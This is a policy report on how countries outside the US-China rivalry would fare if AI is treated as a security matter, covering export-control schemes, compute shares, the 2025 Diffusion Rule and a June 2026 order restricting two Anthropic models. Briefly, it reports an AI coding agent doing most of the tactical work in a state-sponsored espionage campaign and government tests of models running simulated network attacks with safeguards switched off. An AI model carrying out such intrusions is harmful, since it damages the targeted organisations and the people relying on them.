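# Third countries in a securitised AI world: how states outside the US-China rivalry would fare

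## The scenario and the countries it concerns

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier models. Every other state is in that respect a third country, whether an American ally, a partner of China or close to neither. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that American organisations produced forty notable models in 2024, Chinese ones fifteen and European ones three. Much of the difference comes from money. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, and the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

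How third countries fare depends a good deal on how the governments in Washington and Beijing see AI. They will want to sell it if they see it as a product, but if they see it chiefly as a matter of national security, they will restrict who gets it and ask for something in return. In the July 2025 AI Frontiers essay *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht called the second possibility a "securitized world". Less than a year later, this scenario began to come true when an American order cut off foreign users' access to two AI models.

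### Securitisation

The term "securitisation" comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars who worked on security at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute in the 1990s. Ole Wæver coined it, and he, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In that account, somebody with authority, usually a government, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state, and asks for measures that the ordinary rules would not allow. The issue becomes a security issue only if the audience accepts this. An attempt without that acceptance is just a "securitising move". Danger alone does not make something a security issue, and the theory is not a test of whether the threat is real.

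In the case of AI, the exceptional measures are mostly export controls, laws that require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreigners. Such controls are harder to justify for a chatbot that banks and programmers use every day than for missiles, and the audience includes companies that stand to lose sales and allied governments that stand to lose the product. So far the American audience has only partly accepted the case for controls. The Trump administration withdrew the 2025 rule that ranked countries for chip access before the rule's main obligations took effect, and it lifted the 2026 order within weeks. Securitisation of AI is therefore a matter of degree, and governments can reverse it.

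### Leicht's three worlds

Leicht complains that neither great power has worked out what winning the AI race would mean. He describes three current ideas. The first is military: advanced AI gives a decisive advantage in war, perhaps through cyberattack or better strategy. A government that believes this wants to get the technology first and then guard it, even from friendly states, because their data centres may leak it and their traders may pass chips on to the enemy. The second is economic and treats AI like oil. A seller that hopes to dominate the market has little use for bans and exerts influence through price and supply. Leicht interprets both the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and China's habit of giving good models away in this way. The third idea falls between the other two and is a contest for spheres of influence, in which a great power sells AI on conditions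 and the buyer shuts out the rival.

Three facts about the technology limit which idea a government can sensibly act on, and all three have moved since he wrote.

One factor is how useful AI is for fighting compared with its use in the economy. In a separate essay on middle powers (states with a capable government and economy but no frontier developer), Leicht conceded that obvious security applications had yet to appear. They have since appeared, at least in cyberspace. In September 2025 the American developer Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's own coding agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski, who recount the episode, add that such campaigns have so far got in through familiar weaknesses like unpatched systems and default passwords,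 rather than by defeating sound defences. They also report a July 2026 test by British and American government institutes, in which the strongest American models completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network six or seven times in ten. The attack would take a human expert about twenty hours.

Another factor is how far other models lag behind the frontier. A government gains little by restricting access to a model if a rival publishes an equally good one a few weeks later. The relevant followers are open-weight models, whose learned parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Leicht put their lag at roughly half a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities alone.

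However, the follower's lag in months is a poor measure of its shortfall in capability, because half a year can matter a lot when progress is fast. In the July 2026 test, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished the simulated attack once in ten attempts. On 41 tasks that called for a working exploit against recent flaws in a browser component, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most severe result. The best closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers, did so on about twenty. The institutes had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have seen a smaller difference.

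The last of the three is whether American chips stay scarce. Leicht thought the scarcity might ease if Chinese suppliers caught up, or if other designs such as Google's took pressure off Nvidia, the dominant maker. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled in a single quarter, to the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100s. But Google is also an American company, so buyers who switch to its chips from Nvidia's would still depend on Washington. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

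Leicht derives three worlds from these ideas and constraints. In the securitised world, both great powers share their best models and chips only with a trusted circle, so a middle power "must pick a patron to stay in the game". In the mercantilist world, AI is for sale, and a country needs only a good source of income to buy it. It can even play the two sellers off against each other, as he thinks India has tended to do. In the world of clashing doctrines, the United States restricts access to its models while China, unable to close the gap, spreads cheap, open ones to win friends and revenue. A third country must then choose between expensive frontier models and cheap, less capable ones, without knowing whether the restricted capabilities will prove essential.

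The three ideas of victory do not correspond one to one with the three worlds. Leicht classes the Biden administration's 2025 rule under spheres of influence, yet he illustrates the securitised world with a map of the countries the rule favoured. These choices are more consistent than they look, because a government that restricts AI for military reasons still has to decide whom to exempt, and it can attach conditions to those exemptions. The third of the three worlds looks most like late 2026, with American controls that come and go and Chinese developers that keep publishing.

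### Why a country must be indispensable and trustworthy

Money is enough to secure access in the mercantilist world. In the AI Frontiers essay, Leicht argues that a middle power in the securitised world keeps its access only if it is both strategically indispensable and demonstrably trustworthy, like the close allies with whom the United States shares nuclear and intelligence secrets. Indispensability gives the supplier a reason not to shut the country out, and trustworthiness reassures it that the country won't let chips, model weights or secrets slip to the rival.

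Becoming indispensable addresses the first worry. A state is indispensable when it is so deeply involved in the supplier's production chains or alliances that excluding it would hurt the supplier too. Leicht explains elsewhere that if AI multiplies the output of a country's existing industry and armed forces, an ally with a large industrial base adds to what AI can multiply. The United States could therefore find it worthwhile to share some of the technology with Germany or Japan if it were in a tight race with China. Addressing the second worry requires hardened data centres, enforcement of export-control law and protection for model weights. A state needs both indispensability and security, because the supplier can easily drop a secure state that has nothing it needs. If a state makes a vital product but lets technology leak, the supplier has a reason to look for a substitute or to pressure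 the state until the leaks stop.

One weakness of this argument is that being indispensable helps a country only if the supplier believes the country might withhold its contribution, and hinting at this makes the country look less trustworthy. Being trusted also takes time to help. The June 2026 order, for example, made no exception for allies at first.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

Fifteen months after Leicht, three researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, divided possible futures differently. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) use two technological variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and what they call the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Together these give four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered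 Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

Chokepoint World is the scenario with fast progress and a large premium. One or a few companies build systems that others cannot easily copy. Vast amounts of computing power drive the gains. The developers learn to prevent distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs), and export controls help preserve the American lead in chips. The gap between American and Chinese systems then grows quickly, and the United States has the motive and the means to restrict access to its best systems. Security agencies press for narrower distribution, while allies lobby for tiered access that would at least include their government agencies.

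This is Leicht's securitised world, though the reasoning behind it is different. Judging by its name, Tiered Access is the milder version, in which the premium is still worth rationing but progress is slow enough that the owner can share with friends. The other two names suggest a small premium and a contest to deploy cheap AI first. Securitisation would make little sense in those scenarios, since a country denied access could download a tolerable substitute.

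In Leicht's scheme, a government chooses a doctrine within technical limits and can choose badly, whereas in the Carnegie grid, restrictions follow from the state of the technology. The June 2026 order fits Leicht's scheme slightly better. Washington acted when open models were only about half a year behind in cyber capabilities, apparently because it judged the new models dangerous. Danger is Leicht's first variable and is on neither Carnegie axis. A defender of the Carnegie grid could fairly reply that the order did not last.

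A second difference is that the grid has one frontier and one premium, so none of its corners represents a world where America restricts its models and China gives its own away. Leicht thinks that world is the hardest for everyone else. The grid does include the speed of progress, which is missing from Leicht's list of variables and matters because a six-month lag hurts a country far more when models improve quickly. Winter-Levy and colleagues partly agree with Leicht on what to do. They hold that leverage at a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost every future, which matches the half of Leicht's formula about being indispensable.

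Both schemes assume that securitisation strengthens the leaders' hold over other countries. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) argues the opposite. Governments that fear dependence will pay for alternatives, even ones below the cutting edge, and the result may be a more securitised and fragmented industry that neither the United States nor China can easily dominate. Whether that happens depends largely on the frontier premium, since second-best AI protects well against dependence when it is nearly as good as the best.

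### How control works, and at which layers

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the general mechanism in 2019 and named it weaponised interdependence. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to gain power over others. The state can cut an opponent off, which they call the chokepoint effect, and it can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Their examples were the messaging system that banks use for international payments and the infrastructure of the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the idea to frontier AI, where the hubs are a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them.

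The panopticon effect also applies to AI, though writers on AI mostly discuss the chokepoint effect. A user of a hosted model sends questions and documents to the developer's computers, where the developer may be able to see them, and a government with power over the developer may be able to ask for them. Anthropic put this visibility to benign use when it detected the 2025 espionage campaign. The visibility doesn't extend to people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

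A great power can cut off supply at several layers. The deepest is chipmaking tools, without which a country cannot make advanced chips, and the next is the chips themselves. The United States tightened controls on exports of both to China from October 2022. A ban at these layers works slowly, because the chips a country already has keep running while it falls behind over several years.

The cloud layer, which is computing power rented in somebody else's data centre, has stayed surprisingly open. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that American rules generally let Chinese customers use chips located outside China, subject to limits on end use and a check against sanctions lists.

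The 2025 rule on chip access was the first to put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. A government can stop a company from releasing weights, but because weights are a file, it can do very little about copies that people already have. Woodward and Rogoyski recall the American attempt to restrict the export of strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed because the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software.

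Hosted models are the last layer and the one most people use. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the customer receives only its answers. Until June 2026, American law had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of such a service as an export. The order issued that month was the first enforcement of export controls against a running model. Customers can lose access to this layer quickly, as they did then, because they have no stockpile to fall back on.

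A country that controls one layer of AI may still depend on others for the next. Running an open-weight model to get answers, known as inference, still requires chips, and Leicht points out that newer models need more inference for each good answer. The term "sovereign AI", which usually refers to AI capacity that a state controls itself, therefore means little unless the layer is specified. Countries that use open-weight models also depend on someone continuing to publish them. China has its own export controls, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that states which treat Chinese models as insurance against Washington are exposed if Beijing changes its policy.

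A supplier that closes a chokepoint gives its customers a reason to find an alternative. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that this possibility was enough to make Russia, China and Europe each pay for their own satellite system (GLONASS, BeiDou and Galileo), at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe did so even though it was an American ally. Building an alternative to American AI would be harder, because private investment in the American industry in 2025 alone exceeded the cost of all three satellite systems.

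### Who has the compute

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs models, is the part of this that can be counted. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, from customs records, that about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for all third countries together. The American share is still growing, and reached 78 per cent of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026, according to a report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has a larger share by number of chips, about 18 per cent of the world total, but many of its chips are weaker models.

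Older texts often put the United States' share at 75 per cent and China's at 15. Those figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and cover the machines in one dataset, so the difference between 15 and 10 per cent is not evidence that China's share has fallen.

These figures count chips by location, but who owns the chips may matter more to a third country. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone has about a quarter. A data centre can thus stand in a third country, use its electricity and count towards its national total while an American company decides who may use it. The company could also restrict access without government orders. Segal suggests that such firms could cut weaker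 states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over tax or content moderation.

### Kinds of third country

Leicht uses the G20 without the United States and China as shorthand for the middle powers. That is too narrow for this report, because it excludes Kazakhstan and most of Africa. It also groups together countries with very different bargaining positions.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) gives a better idea of the variety among countries. It divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and records for each country which positions its companies hold and which activities take place on its soil. Swiss companies have links to nine positions, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese companies have links to one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips for other firms. Neither kind of link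 by itself gives the government control.

Allies such as Germany, Japan and Canada start with trust and tend to expect an exemption, but they may not get one. Leicht notes that some American policy writers have doubts about sharing even within the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Chatham House nonetheless considers deliberate alignment with one of the two great powers the most coherent path for many middle powers, since a small budget spread over many partners buys little.

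A non-aligned state with resources has energy, capital, minerals or a big market, and would like to sell to both the United States and China. Diplomats call this hedging, which means keeping ties with both great powers so as to depend on neither. Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates and India are all partly in this position. It is comfortable in a mercantilist world, but in a securitised one each great power may treat a state's ties with the other as a risk of leakage.

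A transit state matters because smuggled chips pass through it on their way to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all Chinese compute. A country such as Malaysia can therefore face demands to police a trade in goods it neither makes nor uses.

A country holds a chokepoint when it controls something for which nobody has a substitute. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips. Leicht's list of bottlenecks also includes South Korean and Japanese robotics and German manufacturing. These are real strengths, but buyers can find other robot makers, so a threat to withhold robots is weaker.

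The states at the far end, including most African countries, have almost no compute. They have little to withhold and often little to spend, and they get their AI from hosted services and free downloads. Leicht expects them to have the least leverage, and adds that AI may disrupt the digital jobs their workers have been moving into. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* is more hopeful about emerging economies in general. It describes them as increasingly important partners and customers, and says the US has a narrow and probably shrinking opportunity to shape how AI spreads. If that is right, a poor country's choice of supplier has some value to the suppliers, at least for now.

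A country can be of more than one kind. The Netherlands is both an ally and the holder of a chokepoint, and its alliance affects how freely it can use the chokepoint. A country's category alone is not enough to predict how it will fare, so each case needs the same four questions. What did a great power restrict, and at which layer? What did it demand in return, such as money, exclusion of the rival's equipment or police work at the border? What alternatives or leverage did the country still have, such as other suppliers, open models or something to withhold? What did the country end up with, counting delivered chips and usable models separately from those announced?

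## The 2025 American rule that ranked countries for chip access

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department announced a rule that sorted the world's countries by how many advanced AI chips they could buy. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which most commentators call the Diffusion Rule, came from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls. The bureau had required licences for sales of such chips to China since October 2022 and to a longer list of countries since October 2023, but buyers elsewhere generally needed none. The new rule required a licence for sales to buyers anywhere, with exceptions. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it.

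### The three tiers

The top tier consisted of the United States and eighteen allies. The twelve in Europe were the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The other six were Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The bureau said it chose allies whose governments had measures to stop chips from reaching adversaries and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served American and allied security. Companies based in these places could keep buying chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them on.

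The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, an existing list called Country Group D:5. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* names 22 of them. They include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti and the Central African Republic, which are not suspected of building frontier models. Licence applications for this tier carried a presumption of refusal, much as before.

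Every other country was in the middle tier and had a cap on chip imports. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of these countries at about 120, though subtracting the other two tiers from the list of UN members leaves about 150.

The ranking fits Leicht's formula of indispensable and trustworthy fairly well for countries important to chipmaking, since the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea were all in the top tier. It fits formal alliances less well, because Poland and the Baltic states faced a cap on chip imports despite being NATO members, while Ireland, which is militarily neutral, did not.

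A company's tier also depended on where its ultimate parent had its headquarters. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* gives the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority owner, which would have counted as Chinese.

### What the caps allowed

The bureau set the caps in units of "total processing performance" (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles:

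TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed printed on the datasheet. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length corrects for that. Nvidia's H100, for example, does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of roughly 15,830. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which the bureau did not count because it relies on skipping zeros in the data.) The worldwide licence requirement started at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for very dense chips.

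A middle-tier country could install a total of 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027. Dividing by the H100's score gives 49,901 chips, the figure TrendForce reports from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. This is usually rounded to 50,000. The same division converts the rule's other allowances into numbers of H100s.

| Allowance for the middle tier | TPP | H100 equivalents |
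|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders, per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| One country whose government had an agreement with Washington | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| One approved national company in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| The same company, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 269,900 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

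The national cap of 50,000 H100s is very little for a frontier developer, though a lot for a university. With cooling and networking, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so a country's allowance would need about 70 megawatts. American developers now build campuses of around a gigawatt, which could power some 700,000 H100s, fourteen times the national cap. The bureau set company allowances about a year behind the cluster it expected the most advanced models to need, which implies that it expected a leading cluster in late 2026 to have about 320,000 H100 equivalents, more than six times the national cap.

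TrendForce also reports the think tank's warning that the caps would shrink as hardware improved. The number of chips allowed would indeed fall. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a cap of 790 million allows only about 22,000 of them. The total computing power allowed would stay the same, but capped countries would fall behind the frontier, because the cap stayed fixed for three years while everyone there kept growing.

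### Ways past the cap

Many chips could reach a middle-tier country without counting against its cap. Any buyer there could take about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence if it bought directly rather than through a distributor and certified that it was within the limit. Thirty unrelated companies doing this could together import as many chips in one year as the national cap allowed. But each company would have only a small cluster, and the bureau was worried about large ones.

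Companies could get more chips by becoming "validated end users", approved owners of data centres. Those headquartered in top-tier countries could apply for universal status, a single approval to build anywhere outside the bottom tier. Such a company had to keep at least three quarters of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with two million H100 equivalents could therefore have put 140,000 of them in Brazil, for example, almost three times Brazil's own cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that these chips did not count towards the host country's cap.

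Companies from the middle tier could apply for national status separately for each country they built in. This status came with the allowances in the last three rows of the table. A company could get national status only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and the bureau could revoke the status if either government ended the arrangement.

Governments had another reason to negotiate, since an agreement could double the national cap. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), such agreements would align a country's export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with America's. But doubling the cap was probably less valuable than having a company with national status. By the end of 2026, the doubled cap would have allowed the whole country about 100,000 H100s, while one such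 company could have had 270,000.

A middle-tier country that wanted serious computing power quickly therefore had two realistic options. It could sign an arrangement with Washington, or host a data centre owned by a company from the United States or another top-tier country and rent computing power from it.

### What approved companies had to do

The bureau's conditions for approval concerned security and distance from China, not money. A company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from bottom-tier countries, or on equipment that American telecoms regulators had blacklisted. Even non-American companies had to follow American rules on investing in Chinese technology. Companies also had to report almost any Chinese shareholding and have no ties to the Chinese armed forces or intelligence services.

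The data centres had to meet the standard that American agencies require of cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data. Server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within fifteen minutes. People who had worked for the Chinese government could not enter unescorted. Twice a year, the company had to account for its chips at each site. Applicants for national status also had to list their current and potential customers and explain how they could prove that chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers.

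These last requirements would have given Washington a good view of who was using AI computing power in middle-tier countries and for what, an example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. They also made the company help enforce the rule, since the bureau could audit it and withdraw its status.

### The control on model weights

The bureau required a licence for the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations. It considered computation a fair proxy for what a model can do, but conceded that better measures might appear. It also argued that a single theft would be permanent, because a thief can copy the file without limit. By default, it would refuse a licence to any company headquartered outside the top tier. Top-tier companies could store such weights in a middle-tier country, but only in facilities that met the security conditions.

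Performing 10^26 operations was still physically possible under the caps. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so 50,000 of them in one cluster would take about two months. The bureau intended to let middle-tier countries build any model short of the frontier, which was moving.

If a company in a capped country had trained such a model on American chips, the weights would have fallen under American jurisdiction, and the company would have needed a licence from Washington to send its own model abroad. It could not easily have avoided this by renting computers, because the rule barred approved companies from training models of that size for customers from outside the top tier, and buyers in the top tier had to promise not to rent out enough computing power to train one.

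The bureau did not restrict open-weight models. It judged that their benefits to small firms and safety researchers outweighed the risks for the time being, and noted that no open-weight model was then known to have crossed the threshold. It also exempted closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model. Because open-weight models follow the frontier closely, many closed models would probably have become exempt within months of release.

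The rule required no new licence for ordinary use of a hosted model over the internet. The bureau presented this as how the whole world would keep benefiting from the best AI. The June 2026 order showed that Washington could cut off that access too.

### The case for the rule and the objections

The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) described the rule's aim as setting the export and security terms for the market in the most powerful AI systems. The bureau began its argument with diversion, citing public reporting that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries without controls. A licence requirement that covered only some countries would let such buyers go through the others, so the bureau wanted to see all large sales.

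Epoch AI's later smuggling estimate supports the diagnosis, since it suggests that the leak was large. It is less clear that the caps would have stopped it. A front company willing to lie about where its chips are going would also sign a false certificate, and the small-order exemption would have let it buy 1,700 H100s without a licence. The reporting duties might have made repeated use of the exemption easier to spot, but only if the bureau had enough staff to check. The United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* lists limited enforceability among the main criticisms, along with vague language and harm to innovation and international cooperation.

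The other half of the case was that a large cluster in a poorly protected place could let an adversary steal a frontier model or train one, even without smuggling. The bureau also worried about American leadership, but it accepted that American developers would need to build abroad. Its caps and percentages were meant to allow this while keeping most of the capacity in the United States and allied countries. The argument about large clusters is stronger than the one about smuggling, because a gigawatt data centre is hard to hide and its owner has a reputation to lose. But it depends on computing power remaining the main constraint on who can build dangerous models.

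Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia and other companies opposed the rule from the day it was announced. One worry for the industry was that capped customers would turn to China. China had few chips to offer them, because Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia and China wants those chips itself. The history of GPS suggests that the worry is more serious over a longer period, since a government can renew a cap every few years.

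Complaints that the rule was complex were fair. A data-centre owner in the middle tier had to work out which exceptions it could use, whether to seek approved status, and whether its chips counted against a country or a company. Much of this complexity, though, came from provisions that loosened the control, and a flat cap would have been simpler but worse for most third countries.

### How the middle tier was affected

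The rule split the European Union, placing ten of its 27 members in the top tier and leaving out seventeen, among them Poland, Austria, Portugal, Greece and the three Baltic states. Goods normally move freely inside the EU, but the owner of a data centre in Germany who bought chips under the exemption would have had to promise not to transfer them to a Polish firm without permission from the US government. The European Commission objected on the day the rule was announced. In a joint statement, its commissioners for technology and trade, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, argued that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's interest, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

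Switzerland was also in the middle tier, with India, Israel and Singapore. The exemption for top-tier locations excluded companies with headquarters outside that tier, so a Swiss bank would have needed a licence for anything beyond a small order of chips, even for a data centre in Frankfurt.

India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same cap of 50,000 chips as Luxembourg, because the bureau did not adjust for population or the size of the economy. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, describes ways around the cap, including the small-order exemption and the separate allowances for approved companies. India has many large firms that could each have used these routes, so its position was better than the cap implied. But the allowances for approved companies would have required the Indian government to reach an arrangement with Washington.

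None of these countries had time to test the system. The rule did not take away any chips they already had, and the Commerce Department never enforced the rule's main requirements.

### Why the rule fell, and what replaced it

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and write another. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the Commerce Department calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The department promised a much simpler rule that would ensure American dominance in AI. It also complained of damage to diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. This was a move towards Leicht's economic idea of the race, in which selling brings influence.

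The rescission only partly loosened controls, because the department tightened others on the same day. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three documents: a policy statement on chips that train AI models, advice to industry on preventing diversion, and guidance on Chinese chips. Nextgov describes the last as a warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. The legal theory was that Huawei had made the chips with American technology in breach of the rules. Third countries were therefore still under pressure to avoid Chinese equipment, but they no longer had a published number of American chips to expect in return.

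Because the Diffusion Rule was not enforced, exporters went back to the older controls. Buyers in countries on the 2023 list, which include the Gulf states and Central Asia, need a licence, and the bureau decides each application case by case. Buyers in most other third countries don't need one unless they have a Chinese parent company or the exporter has reason to suspect diversion.

Governments have negotiated large purchases directly with Washington, as Steptoe's lawyers thought they might. The main example is the chip agreement with the United Arab Emirates. In July 2025 President Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, models and applications, and the government can help with financing. The programme does not replace licensing, so a package for a country on the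 2023 list still needs approval.

The administration has since extended case-by-case licensing to China. *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Chinese buyers can apply for chips with a TPP below 21,000 if the same products are readily available in the United States and shipments stay within a set share of American volumes. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as an H100, qualifies. From January 2026, a Chinese company could therefore apply for a chip that the bureau had planned, a year earlier, to count against Poland's quota.

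The promised simpler rule has been slow to arrive. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that the department was planning a new general approach to chip exports and denied that it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule. The article notes that the Diffusion Rule never required buyers to invest in American AI infrastructure. A new rule that did would cost poor countries more than the guards and audits the old one required.

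It is hard to say whether the change has been good for third countries. Those that faced no licence requirement before 2025, including Switzerland and the seventeen capped EU members, are clearly better off without a cap. A rich state with something to offer can also negotiate for far more than 50,000 chips. But a small country on the 2023 list has lost a presumption of approval up to a known amount, and must now ask for a decision that officials can make on any grounds.

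In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the Commerce Department's announcement that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect at that point. Exporters who ignored it were relying on the department's promise not to enforce it.

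## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of two AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign customers from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Even the Diffusion Rule had not restricted ordinary use of hosted models.

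### From restricted release to worldwide shutdown

Anthropic announced Mythos in early April 2026 but did not put it on general sale because it was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. About 50 organisations received a preview version through Project Glasswing, whose members use the model to find and repair flaws in their own code. At the launch, Anthropic reported that the preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

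On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations from more than fifteen countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of fourteen of the countries. Most are American allies, but the list also includes Switzerland and India, both of which the Diffusion Rule would have capped. The new members reportedly included Samsung and NATO (9to5Mac, 2026). At this stage, a private company decided which foreign institutions to trust after talking to the US government.

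President Trump signed an executive order on AI security the same day. According to Compliance Week, he told the Treasury and two security agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that passed questions about hacking or dangerous biology to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for Glasswing partners only. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 pm on 12 June. It covered foreigners inside the United States who were not permanent residents, and even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company's other models stayed available.

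The department partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports more than 100 approved companies and institutions. An Indian engineer at an approved American company could therefore use the model, while the Indian institutions that had joined Glasswing earlier that month could not.

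OpenAI announced a restricted release of its new GPT-5.6 on the same day. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that the company limited the preview to government-approved partners at the administration's request and planned a wider release within weeks. Because OpenAI agreed to the limit, there was no order for a foreign customer to challenge in court.

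The department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access to other partners, including foreign ones.

### A private letter and a disputed law

American exporters normally learn from published regulations which exports need a licence, but the Bureau of Industry and Security can also write privately to a single company to say that a particular export now needs one. Such an "is-informed" letter takes effect at once, without the public comment that usually precedes a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the bureau has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.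 The June letter was unprecedented in its breadth because it applied to foreigners everywhere.

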